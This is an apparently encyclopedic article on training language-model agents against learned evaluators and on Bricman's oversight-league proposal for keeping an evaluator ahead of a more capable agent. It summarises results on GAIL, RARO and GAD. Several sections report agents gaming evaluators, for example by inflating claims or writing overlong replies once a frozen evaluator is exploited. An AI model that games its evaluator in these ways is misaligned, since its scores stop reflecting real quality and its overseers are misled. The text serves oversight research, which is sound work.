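# Training an AI agent against a learned evaluator, and what changes as the agent grows more capable

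## What an agent and an evaluator are, and why both would be trained

Training an AI system against a learned evaluator means using one machine-learning model, the evaluator, to score the actions or answers of another, the agent, and training the agent on those scores. In the simplest version, developers train the evaluator once and keep it fixed while the agent learns to earn high scores. In more ambitious versions, they alternate between training the two, so that the evaluator learns to tell good examples from the agent's latest attempts and the agent learns to produce attempts that still score well. Researchers have used such schemes to generate images, to teach simulated robots to move and to train language models on tasks that have no answer key. Some have also proposed them as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them.

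For example, a scientist might describe a project to the agent, a language model, which then writes a two-hundred-word grant abstract to persuade a review panel to fund it. A program can count the words and check the spelling, but it can't check whether the abstract is clear, honest about what the project can deliver, and interesting to someone who has already read forty others. For tasks like sorting a list or solving an equation, developers can use a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the answer, for instance with a unit test or an answer key. They need another way to score the abstract.

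### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The agent receives a prompt $x$ (the project description) and writes an answer $y$ (the abstract). Back comes a single number $r(x, y)$, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. Over many rounds this pushes up the average reward,

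$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right],$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent writes $y$ when it receives $x$.

The agent gets a single score for the whole two-hundred-word abstract, without a better version to learn from or a note on which sentence weakened it. It takes many attempts to find out which choices of wording go with higher scores. This is slower than copying good abstracts, but it can produce an abstract better than any the developers have.

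A common way to update a language model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The agent writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four abstracts score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the update makes the wording of the last more likely and the wording of the first less likely, while the middle two have almost no effect.

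This procedure takes no account of why an answer scored well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two kinds of surprise in reinforcement learning. One is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. The other is an agent that finds a bug in its simulator and exploits it for points. Both earn high scores. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what the user wanted. Most real tasks, unlike Go, also have no built-in score.

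### Learning the score itself

As a remedy, Leike and colleagues propose splitting the problem in two. A model first learns *what* to achieve from a person's feedback, and the agent then learns *how* to achieve it through reinforcement learning on that model's scores. Most papers call the scoring model a reward model, and it is the most common kind of evaluator. The split saves a great deal of human labour because people need to judge only a sample of the abstracts, while reinforcement learning can run through far more than anyone could read. It also helps distinguish an evaluator that has learned the wrong aim from an agent that has not learned to meet the aim it was set.

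This approach assumes, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The grant abstract seems to fit, since a program officer who could never write a winning abstract in particle physics can often tell which of two drafts is better. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as finding it, but it holds again if the user also wants an explanation.

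People are inconsistent when they give marks out of ten and steadier when they choose between two drafts, so developers usually collect choices. To turn choices into scores they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the evaluator gives abstract A the score $r(A)$ and abstract B the score $r(B)$, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a person picks A at

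$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and scores of 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B give A about 82%. To train the evaluator, developers collect pairs in which a reader has picked a winner, then adjust the evaluator's weights to make those picks as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log P$ over the pairs. With these scores, the loss is about 0.2 if the reader picked A and about 1.7 if the reader picked B, so training penalises a confident mistake much more than a confident correct prediction.

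The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A score of 2.0 means that an abstract is rated better than one scoring 0.5, not that it is good. The evaluator was also trained only on the kinds of abstract that appeared in the pairs. If those pairs came from an early, clumsy version of the agent, the evaluator's scores for a later, more polished version are extrapolations.

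For this reason developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the version of the agent that existed before reinforcement learning began. The agent then trains on

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Suppose the agent has become a hundred times likelier than the starting model to write a certain abstract. The logarithm is then about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ an abstract that scores 2.0 counts as only 1.54. (Averaged over the agent's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The penalty keeps the agent near the region where the evaluator had data. It does nothing to improve the evaluator, and it holds back good changes along with bad ones.

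### Why the evaluator would keep learning

A frozen evaluator is one that developers train once and do not update while the agent trains against it. Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate what can go wrong when an evaluator is too limited. They imagine one system that answers questions and another that tries to tell its answers from a human's. If the second system can recognise grammar but not content, the first will learn to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. The same would happen with grant abstracts if the evaluator had learned to recognise the style of academic prose and little else. The agent would learn to write fluent abstracts with little content, and they would score highly. An agent games the evaluator when it raises its score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure, or while making that quality worse.

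Co-training is the obvious response. Developers give the fluent, empty abstracts to the evaluator as negative examples, which it should score as bad. They also give it positive examples, which it should score as good. These usually come from a human expert or some other trusted source, and here they might be abstracts by experienced grant writers. Both sets are fluent, so the evaluator has to learn some other difference, perhaps whether the abstract names a method that could answer its own question. Then the agent trains against the updated evaluator, and the cycle repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how the agent's imitations become harder to detect as the agent improves, and how reward becomes harder to get as the evaluator improves.

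The Bradley–Terry formula still works in this setting, with an expert's abstract as the winner of each pair and the agent's as the loser. In ordinary comparisons a person reads both drafts and chooses one, but in this kind of co-training the label depends only on who wrote the abstract. Nobody has to read the agent's draft, and it is labelled the loser even if it is excellent.

### From apprenticeship learning to oversight leagues

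The idea is older than language models. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) started from highway driving. A good driver trades off factors such as following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from the curb. Abbeel and Ng could demonstrate good driving, but they did not believe they could write down the right weights for these factors. So they had an algorithm search for the reward under which the expert beat every agent found so far by the widest margin, train a new agent on that reward, and repeat until even the widest margin was small. They proved that the resulting agent performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance, which is plausible for driving, but nobody has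 such a list of features for grant abstracts.

Ten years later Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, dropped the list of features and trained two neural networks against each other. One generates samples, such as images, and the other estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. They compared the networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve in response to the other. They also warned that the networks' training has to stay synchronized, because if the generating network trains too long without an update to the other, it can end up producing only a narrow range of outputs.

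Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, then applied the idea to tasks like the grant abstract. His Arbital post *Mimicry and meeting halfway* uses the example of writing an explanatory document of a given quality, with no formal way of deciding whether the writer has succeeded. Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI system, both attempt the task, and Eva, a second AI system, guesses who wrote what. Arthur trains to pass for Hugh. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, while always doing the task properly, so that his examples stay within what Arthur can learn. A human grant writer in Hugh's position would avoid flourishes that the agent cannot yet manage. A companion Arbital post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, matches the three characters to the parts of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, with Hugh as the expert, Arthur as the reinforcement learner and Eva as the step that finds a new reward.

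*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) joined the two technical lines. Copying an expert one action at a time tends to need a lot of data, because small errors lead the agent into situations the expert never met, where it makes larger ones. Inferring the expert's reward avoids this problem but often requires a full run of reinforcement learning at every step of the inference. Ho and Ermon showed that inferring a reward and then learning from it amounts to matching the situations and actions the expert produces, and that an evaluator in the style of the 2014 networks can guide this matching directly. Their method beat its competitors by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks. The updates it builds on limit only how far the agent moves from its previous version, so many small updates can still take it far from where it began.

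The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) still treats adversarial methods as one of the main branches of imitation learning. It adds that an imitation learner is not generally supposed to outperform its expert, although some methods try to.

In 2022, Bricman used the same machinery for a different purpose in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a collection of alignment proposals from a program called Refine. The proposal, called the oversight league, is to train an agent and an evaluator together while giving the evaluator extra training so that it stays ahead of the agent. The name echoes AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, which improved by playing against a league of opponents. Bricman hopes that the agent will learn to follow the evaluator, and that the evaluator, trained on a fixed set of human-approved examples and a growing supply of subtler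 bad ones, will learn to track what people want. The agent may surpass the expert and become much more capable than any person, and the evaluator has to keep up with it.

### The five premises

Bricman measures an evaluator's capability by how well it resists being gamed. The evaluator's lead is how far that capability exceeds the agent's ability to game the evaluator. The argument for oversight leagues has five premises.

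1. **Nobody will write human values down exactly in time.** Before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, the best that developers are likely to have is an approximate model of what people want, and so an imperfect evaluator.
2. **A capable enough agent can game any fixed evaluator.** Behind this is the idea that one line ranks agents and evaluators alike. An agent that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will at some point pass it, and from then on can game it.
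3. **Human judges cannot improve fast enough.** People can get better at evaluating, but not at whatever rate the agent's progress demands. Short of some technology that augments human abilities, a sufficiently capable agent would eventually game them too.
4. **There is a small lead at which both sides still learn.** An evaluator slightly ahead of the agent can resist being gamed and still give the agent something to learn from. Bricman's evidence is that generative adversarial networks work at all, since their two halves are never perfectly matched.
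5. **Once the agent is ahead, the loss is permanent.** Even a brief, minor lead is enough for the agent to settle into behaviour that the evaluator does not detect, and to keep the advantage from then on.

The evaluator must therefore be automated, keep learning, and stay ahead of the agent. Developers need a learned evaluator because nobody can write the aim down. They have to keep training it because a capable agent can game a fixed one, and they can't depend on people reading every output because human judges will fall behind. Training the two together is possible because a small lead is enough for the evaluator to work. The evaluator needs extra training to keep that lead, because two evenly matched learners would sooner or later swap places by chance, and an evaluator that fell behind could not catch up.

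Bricman describes what would follow if each premise were false. If someone did write human values down, or if human judges could keep pace, oversight leagues would be unnecessary, and Bricman would gladly drop them. If no workable lead existed, the scheme might break down. If capability could not be measured on a single scale, the evaluator could be ahead in some kinds of interaction and behind in others, and it would be hard to ensure a lead in all of them. If an overtaken evaluator could catch up, more training might restore its lead, or developers might return the agent to an earlier version. The following sections compare the premises with theory and experiment.

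## How the training game works and what the score measures

An oversight league depends on the evaluator's score, so it helps to know what that score measures before testing Bricman's premises. For an ideal evaluator, the way the two models take turns determines exactly what the score measures.

### One round

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a language model on a task close to the grant abstract. Their agent receives the title of a grant proposal and writes an abstract for it. The positive examples are real abstracts from projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded in the 2026 fiscal year. A round goes roughly like this:

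1. Draw a batch of titles, each with its real abstract.
2. Have the agent reason about each title and write several abstracts of its own. These are the negative examples.
3. Update the evaluator. It receives a title and one abstract and outputs the probability that the abstract is real. Training raises this probability for the real abstracts and lowers it for the agent's.
4. Reward each of the agent's abstracts with the probability the evaluator gives it, and update the agent with GRPO.
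5. Repeat with new titles and the two updated models.

The evaluator never sees the agent's reasoning. The real abstracts come without any, so a trace of it would give the agent away.

Goodfellow and colleagues alternated a few evaluator updates with one agent update (in their experiments, one of each). This keeps the evaluator close to its best as long as the agent changes slowly. They did not train the evaluator fully before each agent update because that would take too much computation and, on a finite set of positive examples, lead to overfitting.

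Write $D(x, y)$ for the evaluator's probability that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a positive example, $p_+(y \mid x)$ for how common $y$ is among the positive examples, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for how often the agent writes it. The game is

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_+}\left[\log D(x, y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(x, y)\right)\right].$$

The first term is high when the evaluator gives positive examples a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives the agent's outputs a probability near 0. Training the evaluator raises the sum. The agent can affect only the second term, and its training lowers that term. A survey of the mathematics of alignment, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), describes the same kind of game for language models and compares it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce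 the demonstrations directly. Both methods aim to make the demonstrations likely, but the game also requires the agent to be the best possible agent for some reward.

### What an ideal evaluator computes

Hold the agent fixed and consider a single answer. Call its frequency among the positive examples $a$, its frequency among the agent's outputs $b$, and the evaluator's probability $d$. This answer contributes $a \log d + b \log(1 - d)$ to the objective. The slope with respect to $d$ is $a/d - b/(1-d)$, which is zero when $d = a/(a+b)$. The ideal evaluator is therefore

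$$D^*(x, y) = \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_+(y \mid x) + \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

Dividing $D^*$ by $1 - D^*$ and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds,

$$\ell(x, y) = \log \frac{D^*(x, y)}{1 - D^*(x, y)} = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the log density ratio: the logarithm of how common an output is among the positive examples divided by how common it is among the negative ones. It is zero for an output that is equally common in both, positive for one that the agent writes too rarely and negative for one that it writes too often. (If the evaluator sees more positive than negative examples, every log-odds score shifts up by the same constant, which leaves the ranking alone.)

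The ratio does not measure quality. An excellent abstract in a style that no applicant uses gets a low score because such abstracts are very rare among the positive examples. If applicants often overstate what their projects can deliver, overstatement gets a high score until the agent does it as often as they do. Bou and colleagues report that human scientists and a panel of language models found their agent's abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts by leading commercial models. That is good evidence that the game did what the formula predicts. But the agent had only a title to work from, so the plans it described had no projects behind them, and a program officer would not want to fund them, however real they looked.

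The score also depends on the agent, because the denominator changes as the agent's habits change. The same abstract can score well in one round and badly in a later one, so a rising average score does not show that the abstracts are improving.

Goodfellow and colleagues substituted the ideal evaluator into the objective and found that the agent then minimises, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero only when the agent's outputs have exactly the same distribution as the positive examples. At that point the ideal evaluator outputs one half for everything. They also proved that the game reaches this point if the evaluator is ideal in every round and the agent takes small steps directly in the space of probability distributions. Real agents are neural networks, and training adjusts their weights instead. The later *NIPS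 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the convergence results depend on convexity and so do not apply in practice. The formula for the ideal evaluator still holds, but training is not guaranteed to make the two distributions match.

### A worked example

Suppose the task is a set of arithmetic problems, and an evaluator can distinguish answers only by whether they are right. The reference answers are right 90% of the time and the agent's 60%. A right answer then has a log-odds score of $\ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$ and a wrong one has $\ln(0.1/0.4) = -1.39$. Right answers score higher because they are more common among the references than among the agent's answers, even though no one has told the evaluator which answers are right. The table shows the same evaluator as the agent improves.

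| Agent's accuracy | Log-odds, right answer | Log-odds, wrong answer | Probability, right answer | Probability, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | −1.39 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.18 | −0.92 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 85% | 0.06 | −0.41 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 90% the signal is gone. The agent still gets one problem in ten wrong, but so do the references, and a wrong answer is no longer a clue to who wrote it. (Above 90%, the scores would start to favour wrong answers.)

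The training algorithm affects how the signal fades. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, so a group of two right and two wrong answers produces the same update whether their scores differ by 1.79 or by 0.01. With an ideal evaluator, the update would favor right answers just as strongly until the gap closed. A real evaluator makes errors, and once the gap is smaller than those errors, the division mostly magnifies noise.

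### Two earlier algorithms in the same form

In the apprenticeship learning of Abbeel and Ng, the evaluator is the weighted sum of driving features. Let $\mu_E$ be the expert's average features over a drive, counting later moments less, and let $\mu(\pi)$ be the agent's. Ho and Ermon write the game as

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\lVert w \rVert \le 1} \; w \cdot \left(\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\right),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights. The weights that separate the two best point straight from the agent's averages to the expert's, and the margin they achieve is the distance between those averages. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee follows from this. If the averages are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, then no weighted sum of the features, including the true one, can tell the two apart by more than $\epsilon$.

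In each round, their algorithm trains a new agent until it reaches the best behaviour for the current weights, instead of taking one small step. It compares the expert with every earlier agent because, if the evaluator responded only to the latest one, a new agent could return to a trick that the evaluator had stopped penalising, and the cycle could repeat. When training ends, the developer can inspect all the agents and pick one, or draw one at random for each drive with suitable probabilities.

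The driving experiments show clearly that the score measures how closely the agent's behavior resembles the demonstrator's. One of the researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm learned to imitate all five. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and 0.23 for the nasty one, so the nasty style's reward function rewarded the agent for crashing.

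A weighted sum is easy to read but limited in what it can express. Ho and Ermon note that if no combination of the chosen features explains the expert's behavior, the agent may match the expert's average on every feature and still behave differently. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, agents trained with weighted-sum evaluators did consistently worse than choosing actions at random. Some developers accept this limit so that people can inspect what the evaluator rewards. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a method for language models that restricts the evaluator to named properties of a response and refits it as the agent changes.

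Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's own method, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Its objective is the one Goodfellow and colleagues used, except that the evaluator scores each action in its situation instead of a whole output, and an optional extra term rewards varied behaviour. Ho and Ermon's evaluator outputs the probability that an action came from the *agent*, the reverse of the convention in the formulas here. The agent again ends up minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, now over situations and actions.

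Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. The experts were agents trained on each task's true score, so the same score could measure how good the imitations were. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, however few demonstrations it had. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while copying the expert one action at a time never got past 60%. Copying did better on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true score.

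### From ratio to reward

The density ratio still has to be converted into a reward, and there are several ways to do this. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard ones on control tasks and small video games. The table below applies three of them, and the plain probability, to the first row of the worked example.

| Reward | Range | Right answer | Wrong answer |
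|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, $\ell$ | unbounded | 0.41 | −1.39 |
| $-\log(1 - D)$, as in GAIL | above 0 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| $\log D$ | below 0 | −0.51 | −1.61 |
| Probability, $D$ | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

All four rewards are higher for the right answer, but they can train very different agents. If the agent can end a game early, a reward that is nearly always negative encourages it to do so as soon as possible. Chirra and colleagues think this is why the log-odds and $\log D$ did badly on the video games. The reward's sign matters less for a language model that writes one answer per prompt, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

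Outliers matter more when the reward is the log-odds instead of the probability. Suppose the evaluator gives four abstracts probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.001. With the probability as reward, GRPO separates the first abstract from the third by 1.07 standard deviations. With the log-odds, the last abstract scores −6.9, which raises the standard deviation so much that the first and third are only 0.30 standard deviations apart. Most of the update then trains the agent to avoid the one terrible abstract, and little of it trains the agent to prefer a good abstract to a mediocre one.

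Bou and colleagues chose the probability because it made their training more stable. They cite theoretical support from *Right in the Right Way* (2026), whose method multiplies a similar evaluator's score by a verifiable reward. The log-odds can grow without limit and make updates noisy, while maximising the probability under an ideal evaluator still minimises a distance between the two distributions. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, an ideal evaluator gives the agent's outputs an average probability of at most one half (in the worked example, the average starts at 0.44). If the average on fresh outputs rises well above one half, the evaluator has not kept up with the agent.

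Chirra and colleagues also had a language model propose about 200 new conversion formulas and kept those that produced the closest imitations. The best was an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It raised normalised returns by 12.5% over GAIL's formula on the game used for the search, and it also did better overall on games and control tasks that the search had not used. Chirra and colleagues suspect that the bounds help, but the bounds can't be the whole explanation, because the plain probability is also an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 and did worst of the three such curves they compared. For actions typical of a random agent, the best curve is almost flat at zero, while the plain probability still gives a reward of about 0.14. The best curve varies mostly over the moderately good actions that make up most of training.

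### Comparing two answers: RARO

All these evaluators look at one output at a time. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025; presented at ICML 2026), Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov found this unstable for language models that reason before answering. As the agent's answers get closer to the expert's, the evaluator ends up guessing, so the agent's rewards become random. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), has the evaluator compare an expert's answer with the agent's answer to the same question and pick the better one.

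The density ratio carries over to pairs. If one of the answers A and B is the expert's and the other is the agent's, the chance that A is the expert's depends on $p_+(A)\,\pi(B)$ compared with $p_+(B)\,\pi(A)$. This works out to

$$P(A \text{ is the expert's}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(A) - \ell(B))}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the log density ratio as the score. In the worked example, an ideal evaluator that sees one right and one wrong answer attributes the right one to the expert with 86% confidence. Once the agent reaches 90% accuracy, every pair is a coin toss. So comparing pairs does not save the signal from vanishing. It does give a real evaluator something to check the agent's answer against, which makes its errors smaller.

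RARO adds a third verdict, "tie". The evaluator receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the agent's, and 0.55 for a tie on the mathematics tasks. A tie therefore gives the evaluator a higher expected reward whenever its chance of picking the expert's answer is below 55%. The agent receives 1 when the evaluator picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. When the two answers are equally good, the agent can receive a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1.

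The evaluator and the agent are the same language model with different prompts. Both roles reason before they answer, and GRPO updates both in the same batch. Half of the evaluator's training pairs come from the current round and half from a replay buffer, which stores all the agent's past answers. The buffer serves the same purpose as Abbeel and Ng's comparison with every earlier agent.

Because of its prompts, RARO's evaluator does not judge answers purely by their resemblance to an expert's. In the examples that Cai and colleagues print, its instructions for mathematics are to determine which answer is correct, not which one an expert wrote. The rewards then train it to pick the expert's answer. The evaluator therefore starts with whatever ability the language model already has to judge correctness, and training adjusts that ability toward identifying the expert's answer.

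Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the agent must combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 published poems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged the agent's poems by choosing between each one and the original.

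| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B (accuracy) | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B (accuracy) | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B (accuracy) | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B (accuracy) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B (wins against the original) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

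On Countdown, RARO performs nearly as well as training with a verifier. The expert answers contain no reasoning, but the agent still learned to search. It tries a combination, checks whether the result is too high or too low, and tries another. Doubling its reasoning token budget raised its accuracy to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%.

The comparison with the verifier is especially informative on Countdown because every expert answer is right. GPT-5 wrote the answers, and Cai and colleagues dropped the problems it could not solve. An ideal evaluator would therefore always recognise a wrong answer as the agent's, and its scores would separate right from wrong as reliably as a verifier does. The shortfall must then come from the evaluator being less than ideal or from the extra difficulty of training two roles at once. At 1.5 billion parameters, the shortfall is 3.3 points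 on Countdown and 9.6 on DeepMath. It is probably larger on DeepMath because checking an answer there often means solving the problem, while checking a Countdown answer takes a line of arithmetic. The DeepMath gap does not clearly shrink with size. It is 6.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 8.7 at 7 billion. RARO still beats every other method that Cai and colleagues tried without a verifier. The best of these reached 49.3% at the largest size.

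The poetry result is harder to interpret. If GPT-5 could not tell the agent's poems from the originals, the win rate would be about 50%, so 25% is a large improvement but still well below that level. The judge is also another language model, and its judgments of poems may differ from a human reader's. The rewards for both roles and the validation score fluctuated during training, although the validation score trended upward overall.

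To see which parts of RARO matter, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time on DeepMath with the smallest model.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for agent and evaluator | 39.4% |
| No tie verdict | 38.6% |
| One answer at a time instead of pairs | 36.9% |
| Evaluator does not reason before its verdict | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

The margin of error on each figure is about two points, which covers the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs. The first two differences could be chance. The last two are more convincing, because they bring RARO down to the level of supervised fine-tuning and because the training records show what went wrong. An evaluator that did not reason output a tie every time, so the agent had nothing to learn from. Without the replay buffer, the evaluator's reward began to swing sharply after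 about 300 steps, as the agent cycled through old tricks that the evaluator could no longer detect. Eventually this evaluator also output only ties.

Cai and colleagues expected the evaluator to need at least as much capability as the agent, and using one model for both roles is a simple way to arrange that. The evaluator then has no advantage in raw ability, but it sees the expert's answer and, on some tasks, has an easier job. On DeepMath, where its job is not easier, they gave the evaluator's role eight times as much weight in training as the agent's.

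Bou and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Their evaluator is a separate model that judges one answer at a time with a single token, without reasoning. On multiplication, a small coding puzzle and a chemistry task, it trained agents as well as a verifiable reward did, provided the evaluator was large enough. So neither comparing answers in pairs nor reasoning is essential to a stable game. Bou and colleagues relied on other safeguards, including a bounded reward and a rule that skips the evaluator's update when it already tells the two sources apart too easily. This rule holds the evaluator back so that the agent still has something to learn from, whereas an oversight league would give the evaluator extra training to keep it ahead.

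## Why an agent can exploit a fixed evaluator

RARO and the method of Bou and colleagues both update the evaluator throughout training. Bricman's second premise implies that training one good evaluator and leaving it alone can't work for long, though it is simpler and takes less compute, because a capable enough agent can game any fixed evaluator. Recent experiments support the premise for learned evaluators of open-ended work, but they also include a few fixed evaluators that the agents did not game.

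### How training finds the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose readers compare a few thousand grant abstracts, each promising between zero and two results, and tend to prefer the ones that promise more. An evaluator trained on these comparisons may learn to give higher scores to abstracts that promise more results, which matches the readers' preferences within that range. If the agent then writes an abstract that promises nine results, the evaluator may give it the highest score yet, because the training data included no such abstracts from which it could learn how readers would judge them.

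The evaluator has to extrapolate because training changes the agent's outputs, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains. Extrapolation alone might make scores too low as often as too high. But the agent learns from high scores, so training favours outputs the evaluator overrates.

This effect can be strong even when the evaluator is right on average. Write an answer's score as $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the evaluator's error. Suppose the two vary independently from answer to answer, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an expected score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. For the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, the expected score is 4.58, and again half of it is error.

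In this example, harder selection still improves quality, but only half as fast as it raises the score. Quality falls when the errors grow faster than quality does, as they do with abstracts that promise more and more results. This is more likely with reinforcement learning than with a single round of selection. Chance errors about single answers soon average out, but if the evaluator overrates a *kind* of answer, the agent is rewarded for it every time, so it writes more answers of that kind and eventually more extreme ones.

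The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that an evaluator has to compress many qualities into a single score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a second reward model to stand in for true quality, and found that the gap between its score and the evaluator's grew predictably as optimisation went on.

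### Freezing the evaluator or training it alongside

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu et al., 2025) compares the two approaches directly. Distillation means training a smaller model, here the agent, to imitate a larger one, here OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, whose internal probabilities are not public. The paper's method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), starts the evaluator as a copy of the agent with an added output for the score. The evaluator trains on pairs that match GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 user prompts with the agent's own replies. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with GPT-5-Chat's reply always the winner, while the agent trains on the evaluator's scores with GRPO.

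Chi and colleagues compared a frozen evaluator with one updated at every step. To give the frozen evaluator a good start, they first fine-tuned the agent on GPT-5-Chat's replies. They then kept the agent fixed and trained the evaluator for two passes through the data to tell the agent's replies from GPT-5-Chat's. When they froze the evaluator and trained the agent against it, the agent began to exploit it after about 300 steps, with replies of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When they updated the evaluator at every step instead, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

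The frozen evaluator may have failed because its training data gave it little reason to learn that 1,300 tokens is too many for a reply. On the main test set, GPT-5-Chat's replies averaged 329 tokens, and the fine-tuned agents' averages ranged from 318 to 329. If the training data looked similar, length hardly distinguished the two sources, and where it did, the longer reply was slightly more likely to be GPT-5-Chat's. Co-training would have turned the first overlong replies into negative examples straight away.

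The table gives the main test set results for co-training. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored each reply against a reference answer of its own. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

| Agent | Score before | Score after supervised fine-tuning | Score after GAD | Tokens before | Tokens after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 414 |
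| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 395 |

GAD beat supervised fine-tuning for every agent. It also did better on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning helped little and sometimes hurt. Chi and colleagues' human annotators preferred GAD's replies more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

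Chi and colleagues saw no sign of gaming under co-training. That judgement seems slightly generous, because the co-trained agents' replies were 13% to 33% longer than GPT-5-Chat's, and an ideal evaluator would have penalised the excess. The largest agent outscored the model it was imitating, perhaps because GPT-4o favours longer replies. Chi and colleagues also reported only the best-scoring checkpoint of acceptable length from each run. Still, this drift is a much smaller problem than replies of 1,300 tokens.

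When the evaluator in co-training had no training before the game began, the 7B agent scored 49.0, slightly below supervised fine-tuning. A larger evaluator did not help the 3B agent, which scored 47.8 with a 7B evaluator and 48.9 with a 3B one.

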